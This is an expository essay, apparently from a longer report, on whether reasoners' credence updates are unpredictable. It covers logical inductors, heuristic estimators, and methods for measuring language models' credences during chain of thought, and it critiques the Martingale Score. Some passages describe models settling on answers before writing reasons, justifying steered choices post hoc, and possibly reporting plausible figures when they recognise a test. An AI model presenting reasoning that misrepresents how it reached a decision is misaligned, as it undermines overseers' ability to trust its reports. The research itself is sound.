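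No reasoner should satisfy the exact reflection principle for every sentence. Let L be the sentence "the inductor's credence in L on day f(n) will be below 0.5". If this credence will be exactly 0.5, L is false, so on that supposition the inductor should have a credence close to 0 in L, whereas reflection requires 0.5. The conflict arises even though the later credence isn't defective, as it might be after a drug or a lapse of memory. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by using a soft threshold, which gives only partial weight to later credences just above p. An inductor has a very low credence in L on the supposition that its later credence in L will be exactly 0.5, but a credence of about 0.5 on the supposition that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5.

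These results concern the inductor's expectations, which could be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove a result about its actual errors. It applies to any sequence of sentences that the axioms prove or disprove, and to any quick rule that selects infinitely many of them, possibly using their prices. The error for each selected sentence is its price minus its truth value, which is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. If the running average of these errors converges, it converges to zero.

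The average need not converge. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on a remote digit of π chosen for that group. The right credence in each sentence is 0.5 if nobody can predict the digits. But just after a group of true sentences, more than 90 per cent of the sentences so far are true, and just after a group of false ones, more than 90 per cent are false. The inductor would look very badly calibrated to anyone who checked at one of these points.

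### No guarantee for any particular day

These theorems describe the inductor's long-run behavior but don't bound how long convergence takes. A gap of 0.05 between the inductor's credence and its expected later credence might last for a billion days.

No program can calculate, for every sentence and margin, a day after which the inductor's credence will stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. With such deadlines, one could find out whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while also checking for a credence that falls outside a margin after its deadline. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor's credence in a sentence that isn't a theorem never approaches 1. But logicians have proved that no program can determine, for every sentence, whether it is a theorem.

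The inductor that Garrabrant and colleagues construct is not much more reassuring. The tenth trader on its list, with a budget of $1, has a weight of 1/2,048 in the combined trader. Since the other budgeted traders in the combination can lose up to $2 in total, the proof allows the tenth trader to win about $4,000 before the combined trader makes any profit. If the tenth trader wins 5 cents each time the inductor makes the same mistake, the inductor could repeat that mistake more than 80,000 times. A trader with an interesting strategy is probably much further down the list, where the weights are smaller and the proof allows even more repetitions.

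A logical inductor's prices can also be completely irrational on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if all its prices on day 23 are set to 0. The same is true of any change confined to a finite number of days. Such a change alters what a trader can win by no more than a fixed amount, so it can't turn a limited profit into an unlimited one.

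Nobody can therefore use the criterion to fault a single stretch of reasoning. An AI might resist bad news about every number it ever tests, and its record could still be the start of a logical inductor's history. Augenblick and Rabin's bound at least lets one calculate that a given amount of movement would be improbable in a good reasoner. The logical induction criterion assigns no probabilities to finite records, so by itself it gives no reason to count even a very long run of bad updates as evidence against an agent.

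A logical inductor need not conditionalize, either. If its prices are all 0 on day 23 and sensible again on day 24, it can't have conditionalized, because conditionalizing never raises a credence of 0. Even on ordinary days, the algorithm calculates its prices from the traders' orders rather than by rescaling the previous day's prices. The 2017 paper concedes that the way the algorithm updates is "not very transparent".

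An inductor's early prices may not even yield sensible conditional credences. On day 17 it might price "A and B" at 0.12 and B at 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second would give a credence in A given B of 1,200 per cent, so Garrabrant and colleagues cap the figure at 100 per cent. An advantage of this freedom is that someone who chooses which proofs to reveal can't keep pushing an inductor's credence up and down by a fixed amount forever, because a trader could then make unlimited profits by buying low and selling high.

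### Estimating from arguments

Mathematicians often make confident estimates that they can't prove. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of counting primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N, where N is a billion. About one number in a billion of that size is prime, so the range should contain roughly 1,000 primes. One can be quite sure that it contains between 500 and 2,000, but proving this might require an impossible amount of checking.

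A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical algorithm, G, that would make such estimates systematically. It takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and outputs G(Y | Π), an estimate of Y based on those arguments. G doesn't look for arguments itself. It resembles a proof checker, but it also accepts arguments that fall short of proof. If one of the arguments proves that Y is at least 0, the estimate must be at least 0. The estimate of a sum must equal the sum of the estimates. But G needn't deduce anything beyond what its arguments show. It should estimate 2 as 2, but it might not estimate 2 × 2 as 4 without an argument.

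In the paper's main example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before G has any information about a digit, it should estimate it as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so its estimate of the sum is 20 × 4.5, or 90. It then receives proofs of the digits, one at a time. The sixth decimal of √101 is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5, and that of √102 is 4, which brings it back to 90. One can continue in the same way:

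| Proofs received | Sum of known digits | Estimate for the rest | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| √101 | 5 | 85.5 | 90.5 |
| √101 and √102 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Up to √107 | 19 | 58.5 | 77.5 |
| Up to √110 | 37 | 45 | 82 |
| Up to √116 | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| All twenty | 78 | 0 | 78 |

An argument can also narrow down a digit without determining it. If G learns only that √101 is between 10.049875 and 10.049879, the sixth decimal must be 5, 6, 7 or 8. G should estimate that digit as 6.5 and the sum as 92.

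The estimate fluctuates a lot and ends 12 below where it began, but neither is a sign of a fault. The squares of its twenty steps add up to 185, close to the 165 expected for random digits. More importantly, G could not have predicted at the start that the estimate would fall.

Christiano and colleagues express this idea in two formulas. The simpler one is *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is a part of Π, then

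G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

The inner term is the estimate that G would give if it had all the arguments in Π. For the proof about √101, this is 90.5, a fixed number that anyone could calculate. But without that proof, G should estimate that number to be 90, its current estimate of Y. This requirement is the martingale condition with arguments in place of evidence.

*Error orthogonality* is a more sophisticated requirement, although it doesn't include iterated estimation unless one makes further assumptions about G. For any expressions X and Y, and any parts Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

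G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0

The first factor is G's error about Y when it has all the arguments. The second is any estimate of X it could have made from some of them. If their product had a nonzero expected value, G could improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of that estimate of X.

Suppose an estimator extrapolates from the digits it has seen. After ten digits with a sum of s, it estimates the total as 2s, although the unseen digits give no reason to depart from 4.5 each and the right estimate is s + 45. Before it sees any digits, it can expect s to be 45, so it expects its later estimate to be 90 on average and meets iterated estimation. But its errors are predictable from s. When s is high its estimate is too high, and when s is low its estimate is too low. The expected product of its error and s is −82.5, so it violates error orthogonality. With the actual digits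 s is 37, so it would estimate 74 instead of 82. (The true total, 78, happens to be exactly halfway between them, so one could never discover the fault from this case.)

### From the estimator's view of itself to its average error

Christiano and colleagues see two difficulties with testing an estimator by its predictions of its own estimates. One is that an estimator can pass by special-casing. Suppose an estimator adds 1 to its estimate for every argument it reads, but when asked to estimate G(Y | Π), it just returns its current estimate of Y. With no arguments, it predicts that it will still estimate the sum at 90 after reading the proof about √101, but its estimate will actually be 91.5. It satisfies iterated estimation perfectly, even though its estimates predictably drift upward.

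The other difficulty is that G is likely to be a complicated algorithm, and checking the property properly requires working out what G would output if given a full description of its own workings.

A logical inductor can't use the special rule, because traders can bet on its actual later price. If it always predicted that its price would stay the same while the price kept rising, a trader would buy tickets that pay the later price and make an unlimited profit.

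Christiano and colleagues have no market to do this work, so they turn to errors that an outsider can measure. They choose a distribution of expressions, such as all sums of twenty digits like the one above, and call an estimator *accurate* with respect to a predictor X if the average of

(Y − estimate of Y) × X

over the distribution is zero. If X is always 1, this just means that the average error is zero. Other predictors test whether the error depends on something one can easily calculate. An estimator can also serve as its own predictor, in which case its errors must not depend on its estimates.

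The AI's first credence of 0.072 has an average error of zero over numbers near a million. But it isn't accurate with respect to divisibility by 3, because no multiple of 3 near a million is prime, so 0.072 is too high for all of them. After the AI has tried dividing by 2, 3 and 5 and moved to 0.271 or 0, its credence is accurate with respect to divisibility by all three, but not yet by 7. The credences of the AI that resists bad news average 0.109 after those divisions, rather than 0.072, so their average error isn't zero.

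Accuracy is easier to check than iterated estimation, but it can be hard to achieve. Christiano and colleagues first consider the expected product of several quantities that follow bell curves and vary together. If each has an average of zero, the exact answer is a sum over all the ways of pairing them up, and 20 quantities can be paired up in more than 650 million ways. They prove that it is #P-hard to calculate even a linear estimator (a weighted sum of a few simple predictors) that is accurate with respect to those predictors. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem of counting the solutions to a puzzle whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists generally believe that no quick method exists for problems this hard. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that calculating an accurate nonlinear estimator is also #P-hard. For approximate accuracy, they find quick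 methods under certain assumptions about the predictors and leave the general case open.

Their other case is the *permanent* of a square table of numbers. To calculate it, one chooses an entry from each row, no two in the same column, multiplies the chosen entries together, and adds up the products for all possible choices. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such choices. Christiano and colleagues consider three predictors of the permanent and obtain an accurate estimator by linear regression, which finds the weights that minimize the average squared error. The remaining errors can't depend linearly on any of the predictors, since otherwise a different weight would have reduced the average squared error further.

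Even so, they take both cases to show barriers to an accurate estimator. Regression guarantees accuracy only for the predictors included and the distribution chosen, so a fourth predictor could still reveal a bias.

### Change that is cheap to foresee

Both models replace "no foreseeable change" with "no change foreseeable by cheap means". The norm applies to an agent's way of thinking about a class of questions, and it needs a limit on computation:

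*No method that stays within the limit, and uses only what the agent had when it formed its first credence, picks out questions from the class on which the agent's later credence is on average higher than its first, or on average lower.*

The limit on computation has to be well below what the thinking itself requires, because otherwise one could foresee any change by doing the thinking first. The tester who gives the AI only prime numbers doesn't reveal a violation, because for large enough numbers, picking out the primes takes as much work as answering the questions. The AI would violate the norm if the tester could tell from the wording of a question, or from the AI's first credence alone, that the AI was about to become more confident.

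Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an agent can satisfy this norm in the long run. They consider an infinite sequence of questions and traders limited to polynomial time. The later credence may come on day 2ⁿ, after far more computation than any trader could do on day n. A trader that could keep picking out sentences whose price was about to rise by a fixed amount could exploit the inductor by buying them early and selling them late, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. The theorem on expected net updates shows that the inductor's own expectation of change also shrinks to zero. Neither result applies to a finite set of questions.

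Christiano and colleagues haven't shown that any estimator satisfies the norm. In iterated estimation, G can use only the set of arguments Π′ to predict its later estimate. Accuracy is a stricter standard than the norm. If an agent's first and later credences both have an average error of zero over the same questions, its average change must also be zero, but the reverse isn't true. For example, nobody can predict which way the coin-tosser's credence will move, but the coin-tosser is overconfident whenever it becomes certain.

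The hardness result is therefore a reason not to demand exact accuracy from a thinker with limited time, but it doesn't refute the weaker norm. It is also consistent with logical induction, which only requires an inductor's foreseeable errors to shrink eventually.

The norm has a gap, however, because a method can be cheap to use and expensive to find. The number 1,000,001 is 100³ + 1, and for any number a,

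a³ + 1 = (a + 1)(a² − a + 1)

Anyone who remembers this can see immediately that the number is 101 × 9,901. The AI had enough information to do the same before it tried any primes. Only about one number in 30,000 near a million has this form, so the oversight does little harm. But the identity can be used to pick out numbers on which the AI's credence starts at 0.072 and always ends at 0, so strictly speaking the AI violates the norm.

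Any finite set of questions can be answered with even less computation by looking up the answers in a list prepared in advance. If such lists counted as methods, almost every useful piece of thinking would violate the norm. Logical induction avoids this problem because no finite list covers an infinite sequence of questions. An inductor handles identities like the one above by eventually considering every polynomial-time method, which also makes it far too slow to use. For a thinker that can't do this, the computation counted for a method should include the computation needed to find it. An AI would then be at fault for not using the identity if it already knew it, but may not be if it would have had to discover it first.

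## What counts as a language model's credence while it reasons

The AI in the story had a credence of 0.60 that 1,000,001 is prime after finding that no prime up to 97 divides it. Nobody can read such a credence directly off a language model. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the program that runs it picks a token and adds it to the text. None of these probabilities is the probability that 1,000,001 is prime. Applying the martingale condition therefore requires choosing what to count as the *first credence*, measured before a stretch of reasoning, and the *final credence*, measured after it.

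Researchers measure a model's credence while it reasons in five ways. They ask the model for a number, have a second model read its text, cut the reasoning short and make the model answer, let it continue many times and count how often it gives each answer, or train a *probe*, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal activations.

How we measure the model's credence can make a large difference. Suppose a model is working out whether 1,000,001 is prime and has just written that 97 doesn't divide it. If we ask for the probability that the number is prime, the model might say 0.60, and if we make it answer immediately, it will probably say "prime". But if it is good at division and we sample a hundred continuations from that point, it will try 101 in every one, find that it divides the number, and end with "not prime", so the share of continuations that end in "prime"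 is 0.

### Asking the model, or reading its text

The probability a model states is the easiest measure of its credence to obtain, and in capable models it is a fairly good one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. The models had to judge how likely something was in some questions and make a decision in others, such as whether to take a bet at given odds. Smolin and Wilder then inferred a single hidden number for each case and used it to predict the replies. In the best models, one stated probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that all the other replies gave together. Weaker models did much worse. They often needed more confidence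 to act when a choice was framed as a bet than when an equivalent choice was framed differently.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests whether a model's stated probabilities could be the beliefs behind its choices. Suppose a model outputs a probability of 0.6 for many claims but acts on only some of them. If the claims it acts on turn out true more often than the rest, its choices use information that the stated probability doesn't reflect.

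One has to interrupt a chain of thought to measure the model's confidence partway through. In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) gave models logical problems, cut the chain at some point and asked for the model's confidence in the answer. *Exploring Belief States in LLM Chains of Thought* objects that if a model recognises the test, it could report a plausible figure whatever its internal state.

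A second model can estimate credences from the text without interrupting the first model's reasoning, as is done for the Martingale Score. But it has no access to what the first model leaves out of the text, and it may work out the answer itself and report its own credence instead. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) discouraged this by letting the second model reply "N/A" when the text so far didn't point to an answer.

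### Cutting the reasoning short

In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* used shortened chains to test whether models had reached their conclusions before writing out the reasons. Boppana and colleagues stop the chain, ask for one of four letters, and record the probability the model gives each. If we instead treated its answer as a credence of 1, the model would break the martingale condition whenever it had any chance of changing its answer, because an agent with a credence of 1 must expect to keep that credence.

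A forced answer can depend heavily on the text just before it. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 90 points at which a small DeepSeek model had the right answer to a mathematics problem, and inserted a sentence with a false claim that the model had made an error and a wrong answer. When they forced an answer immediately afterwards, it was right only 32.2 per cent of the time. When they let the model continue reasoning, its final answer was right 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 94.4 per cent without the inserted sentence.

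If the model's forced answers reflect its credence, it loses confidence and then predictably regains it, which violates the martingale condition. But forced answers may be a poor measure of its credence, because the model had no chance to check the hint before giving them. When it could check the hint, it usually recovered.

### Why resampling always passes

For the share of continuations that end in a given answer, the martingale condition is a theorem. Let s be the text so far, and let q(s) be the probability that the model will end with "prime" if it continues from s. Write sw for the text after the model adds the token w. Every continuation starts with exactly one next token, so by the law of total probability

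q(s) = the sum, over all tokens w, of (probability that w comes next) × q(sw)

The right-hand side is the expected value of q after one more token. The same equation holds for the token after that, and so for any later point in the text.

Suppose the model has three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Probability | Chance of ending in "prime" after it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "So" | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
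| "But" | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| "Wait" | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.60, so before the model picks a token, its chance of ending in "prime" is 0.60. If it picks "Wait", the chance drops to 0.15, but the average change over the three tokens, weighted by their probabilities, is zero.

Zhou and colleagues prove this for any fixed way of continuing, which means that the tester mustn't change settings such as the length limit halfway through. The proof doesn't assume that the model reasons well. Suppose a model picks "Yes" or "No" at random as its first word and then writes a page in defence of whichever it picked. Its chance of ending in "Yes" goes from 0.5 to either 1 or 0, so it passes, just as the coin-tosser did. A pass therefore shows nothing about rationality. A failure would show only that the tester had drawn too few samples or changed the procedure. (With ten continuations,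 a true share of 0.5 comes out at 0.3 or lower about one time in six.)

This measure is a forecast of what the model will write, based on perfect knowledge of how the model works. It can differ greatly from any answer the model could give at the time. On simple arithmetic problems that Qwen1.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters solved, nearly all new continuations from any point in the reasoning also ended correctly, except in the smallest model. But the models' forced answers were hardly better 60 to 80 per cent of the way through the reasoning than at the start.

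The theorem covers only a single fixed event, the final answer of the run. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) has a model answer the same question repeatedly in one text, so that it can read its earlier answers. The probability that the *next* answer will be "prime" can then drift, because the next answer is a different event each time. The paper finds this drift early in the sequence, before the probabilities settle.

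The condition also constrains forced answers. Zhou and colleagues show that the gap between the chance that a forced answer is right and the chance that the final answer will be right equals the expected change in the forced answer's chance of being right as reasoning continues. If an answer forced now has a 75 per cent chance of being right and the final answer has a 50 per cent chance, the forced answer's chance will fall by 25 percentage points on average. They found little harm from continuing. At 379 places in the reasoning where the small DeepSeek model had a correct answer, further reasoning lowered the chance of a correct answer by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of them the model kept its answer in all four new continuations.

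### What a probe picks up

To build a probe, researchers record a model's activations at many points in its reasoning and train a classifier to predict the final answer from them. The classifier doesn't interrupt the model or depend on what the model reports. But because it is trained to predict the final answer, a perfect probe with access to everything that determines the continuation would reproduce q and pass the test automatically. If a real probe fails, the first explanation to consider is a flaw in the probe.

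A probe that seems to show the model has decided on an answer may instead be detecting the word it is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic task in which the model considers several candidate answers. They applied probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. One probe identified the candidate about to be named 97 per cent of the time. A probe of the same kind, trained to find the final answer, was right 22 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for guessing.

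This isn't always the explanation. Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, using a probe that could draw on all the preceding text, and found the final answer much easier to read than the next candidate. The two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, so we can't tell from them which difference mattered.

A probe can also miss information that the model holds. Boppana and colleagues got results near chance from probes that used one token's activations at a time, but good results from probes that combined activations across the text. *Exploring Belief States in LLM Chains of Thought* reports that single-token probes on Gemma-3-27B stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260. This is hard to interpret, because the model may not have had an answer yet, or it may have held the information in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

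### Answers that come before the reasons

If a model has settled on an answer before it starts to write, its text is a poor guide to its first credence. Boppana and colleagues compared probes, forced answers and a second model's reading on the same chains of thought. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, probes and forced answers revealed DeepSeek-R1's answer early on, well before the second model could find it in the text. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. When asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence barely changed.

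On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three measures started near chance and improved together. Some MMLU questions also produced real changes. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first favoured an answer that would be right in Python 2. When the model's text mentioned the difference between the versions, both the text and the probe switched answers.

A tester who takes credences from the text would see a sharp rise in most of those 215 responses. If the probe is right, the model's confidence was high all along and only its reported confidence changed. Any fault would then be in how the model presented its reasoning, not in how it updated. It is safer to take the first credence from the answer the model gives without reasoning, as *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does. Even that answer may not fully capture the model's credence,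 because in the smaller DeepSeek models probes improved during the reasoning while forced answers didn't.

Other work finds signs of a model's answer before the first word of its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) takes a model's activations just before it starts to reason and averages them separately for questions it later answers "yes" and "no". The difference between the two averages serves as a probe. On most tasks, given one question of each kind, the probe ranks them correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Pushing the activations along that difference changes more than half of the answers. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early signs of whether a model would call an outside tool. Their interventions reversed between 7 and 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the model's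 subsequent reasoning often justified the new choice.

These interventions show that the model's state at the start influences its answer, which a probe alone can't show, but not that the model has already decided. For example, we can predict from the outset that a model that divides reliably will call 1,000,001 "not prime", even though it still has to find a factor.

In other cases the decision seems to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) probes a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, the probe scores between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. That is about what one can get from the text alone. At the end, the probe scores 0.976. Whether an answer comes before its reasons therefore seems to depend on the task, and a tester can't assume either order.

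The reasoning also affects the credence a model ends up with. Smolin and Wilder had two models write five pieces of reasoning about each case, and asked for a probability several times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in the replies depended on which piece of reasoning the model had just written. The credence therefore belongs to the model together with a particular text, and another run of the same model may have a different credence.

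### The same answer with different evidence behind it

Two agents can have the same credence and respond differently to new evidence. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads 4 times in 8 tosses, and another has seen 32 heads in 64. If they began with no view about the coin's bias, both should have a credence of 0.5 that the next toss will land heads. Each then sees 12 heads in 16 more tosses. By the standard formula, (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2), the first person should move to 0.65 and the second only to 0.55.

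In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave each model 64 tosses, either written out in order or summarised as a count of heads and tails, and asked for an estimate. They then added sixteen new tosses and measured how far the estimate moved. They used this movement to calculate the *weight* of the old evidence, which is the number of new tosses it was worth. The weight should be 64 in both forms, but it was between 20 and 53 for the written-out tosses and between 9 and 151 for the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

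They also compared cases in which the two forms had led to estimates within 0.02 of each other. After the same sixteen tosses, the estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six models they tested this way. In four models, the estimate from the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one from the written-out record. In the fifth, the estimate from the written-out record moved 2.5 times as far as the one from the summary.

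Li and colleagues suggest that these models estimate the amount of evidence behind an answer afresh from the text each time, rather than keeping a count of it. In support of this, three of the models wrote down the counts when they reasoned before answering, and then gave the 64 tosses a weight between 58 and 67, whether they saw the record or a summary. Among the proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

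The martingale condition can't detect a wrong weight. Suppose a model's estimate is p and its old evidence is worth w tosses. One more toss moves the estimate to (wp + 1)/(w + 1) if it lands heads and to wp/(w + 1) if it lands tails. The expected later estimate is

p × (wp + 1)/(w + 1) + (1 − p) × wp/(w + 1) = p

whatever w is. A model that treats 64 tosses as 9 meets the condition, and so does one that treats them as 151. To find the mistake, one has to compare the size of the change with the amount of evidence.

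### Whether there is a credence to measure

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Interpretationists* hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On this view, Smolin and Wilder's experiment is direct evidence that capable models have credences. The hidden number that Smolin and Wilder inferred for a capable model usually ordered its replies to two cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. It was much less accurate for weak models, so an interpretationist can say that having credences is a matter of degree and that better models have them to a greater degree.

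Sceptics point out that models give contradictory answers when someone rephrases a question, act against their stated probabilities, and violate the probability axioms. Smolin and Wilder reply that people do these things too, but they accept that a sceptic could grant all their predictions and still deny that the model believes anything.

Li and colleagues' smaller models are a harder case for the interpretationist. When asked for an estimate, these models followed a stated rate closely but responded much less to a written-out record of tosses. When Llama-3.1-8B had to continue the sequence, it followed the record closely and responded much less to the stated rate. It therefore has two different probabilities for the same coin, depending on whether it is asked to estimate or to continue the sequence. A bookmaker could buy bets from the model at the lower probability and sell them back at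 the higher one, so the model is incoherent whether or not it changes its mind.

The sceptic can still use the martingale condition. The betting argument needs only prices at which a system will trade, and a program with no opinions can quote prices. If those prices drift predictably, the program's owner can lose money. The sceptic would call this a defect in a forecasting instrument, as with a badly adjusted barometer, rather than irrationality in the model.

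## Testing chain-of-thought updates

The Martingale Score is the most direct attempt so far to find predictable drift in chains of thought. He and colleagues record a model's first credence on each of many questions and how far its credence then moves, and fit a straight line through the results:

change in credence = a + M × first credence

The slope M is the score. If M is 0.1, a credence that starts at 0.8 gains on average 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2. A positive slope means high credences tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. They take the martingale condition to require that the average change be zero at every first credence. If it were, a and M would both be zero apart from chance.

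### Six models and three kinds of question

He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. The forecasting questions came from Metaculus and Polymarket, two sites where people predict events. Other questions came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite counterarguments. For paper review, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews.

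Each model worked under three conditions: no special instructions, a prompt to consider that it might be wrong, and a prompt to argue only for its existing view. It reasoned either alone, step by step, or in a debate with a copy of itself. The models couldn't search for information, and He and colleagues note that they studied only internal reasoning. The experiment therefore tests pure deliberation, even though their argument for the score is about responding to evidence.

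GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave a probability for each question before it saw any reasoning and a new one after every step. The slopes describe the change over one step, so their effect can compound. At a slope of 0.103 per step, a gap of 0.20 between two credences would grow to about 0.33 in five steps.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject had positive slopes, and 48 of those slopes were statistically significant.

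| Subject | Positive slopes, chain of thought | Average size of slope, chain of thought | Significant slopes, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 18 of 18 | 0.037 | 0 of 18 |
| ChangeMyView | 18 of 18 | 0.103 | 4 of 18 |
| Paper review | 15 of 18 | 0.086 | 11 of 18 |

The average for paper review uses the absolute values of the slopes. With the signs included, it falls to 0.057, because three slopes are negative. All three came from the prompt to argue only for the existing view, which should have produced the *most* entrenchment. Perhaps the models argued in the same direction about nearly every paper. If a model always argues for acceptance, every credence ends up near 1 and the lowest ones rise the most, so the slope is negative no matter how entrenched the model is.

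Telling a model to consider that it might be wrong barely changed the average slope, which was 0.072 with that prompt and 0.075 without any. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models trained to reason at length before answering, was clearly less prone to entrenchment than the others. He et al. conclude that debate reduces entrenchment overall. But on paper review, the debate slopes averaged 0.143, well above those for chain of thought, though a debate turn may be longer than a reasoning step.

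They also compared the slopes with accuracy. In forecasting, steeper slopes in either direction went with worse Brier scores, even after they controlled for differences between models, prompts and ways of reasoning. With chain of thought, a slope of zero went with a Brier score just under 0.25, the score a forecaster gets by always answering 0.5, and a slope of 0.04 went with a score worse than 0.25. They found no such link for paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. In a 2021 experiment at another conference, two committees' decisions on the same papers correlated at only 0.58. This explanation is reasonable, but the evidence linking slopes to accuracy still comes only from forecasting.

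These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they forecast about as well as someone who knows nothing. AI forecasters have since probably matched the best human forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). The sizes of the 2025 slopes may therefore be a poor guide to current models, but testers can still use the method, so the meaning of a positive slope still matters.

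### One slope, two opposite faults

The score averages the changes in credence that occurred, whereas the martingale condition concerns the changes the agent expects. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but Molavi's theorem covers only agents with accurate expectations.

Suppose a model gives a first credence of 0.6 to some claims, of which 80 per cent are true, and 0.4 to others, of which 20 per cent are true. It then reasons perfectly and ends at 1 for every true claim and 0 for every false one. Its average credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and falls from 0.4 to 0.2 in the second. The slope of the change in credence against the first credence is 0.4/0.2, or 2, far steeper than any in the study. Yet the model has not entrenched anything. It met the martingale condition, because it expected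 60 per cent of the first group to turn out true, and its only fault was underconfidence at the start.

A second model can get the same score by reasoning badly:

| | Underconfident start, perfect reasoning | Accurate start, entrenched reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| First credences | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Share of claims that are true | 80% and 20% | 60% and 40% |
| Average final credence | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
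| Slope | 2 | 2 |
| Brier score before reasoning | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Brier score after reasoning | 0 | 0.28 |

The score thus tests coherence and calibration together. One can separate them if one knows which claims are true. Write 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Then

final − first = (truth − first) − (truth − final)

so the score equals the slope of the first credence's error minus the slope of the final credence's error, both measured against the first credence. For the underconfident model that is 2 − 0, and for the entrenched one it is 0 − (−2).

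He and colleagues know the outcomes for forecasting and paper review, so their data would allow this calculation. They report that the credences moved slightly closer to the truth on average, as they would if the models had started out underconfident. They also report that steeper slopes went with worse forecasts, which underconfidence at the start wouldn't explain. ChangeMyView, where the chain-of-thought slopes were largest, has no outcomes to check against.

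Overconfidence instead lowers the slope. If a model starts with credence 0.9 in claims that are true 70 per cent of the time and 0.1 in claims that are true 30 per cent of the time, and then reasons perfectly, its slope is −0.5. Language models are often overconfident, and if the models tested were, they entrenched their opinions more than their positive slopes indicate.

Both models in the table violate the weaker norm against changes that take little computation to foresee, since anyone could predict their changes from the first credence. But they need opposite corrections. The underconfident model should have started at 0.8, and the entrenched one should have stayed at 0.6.

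### Errors in the measurements

Noise in measuring the first credence also produces a negative slope. Suppose a model's real first credences have a variance of 0.04 across questions, and measurement adds random errors with a variance of 0.01. When an error makes the first credence look too high, the later change looks too low by the same amount. The covariance between the measured first credence and the measured change is therefore −0.01, even if the model reasons faultlessly. The measured first credences have a variance of 0.05, so the slope is −0.01/0.05, or −0.2. A tester who ignored the noise would wrongly conclude that the model abandons its opinions too readily.

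This kind of noise is common. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that models give different answers when asked repeatedly for the same probability, and that the answers vary most when their average is in the middle of the scale.

He and colleagues checked their judge against other models and two people. Its credences correlated at 0.88 with one person's and 0.72 with the other's, on about 20 problems each, and at 0.78 with DeepSeek V3's on 3,834 problems. If two judges make independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.78 means that 22 per cent of the variance in each judge's credences is noise, about the same share as in the example. Noise can't explain the positive slopes, because it pushes them down. If errors were independent from one step to the next, the real slope could be about 0.3 where the measured one is 0.037. But the errors probably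 weren't independent, since GPT-4o filled in all the figures for a chain in a single reply, and an error that stays the same from step to step doesn't affect the change.

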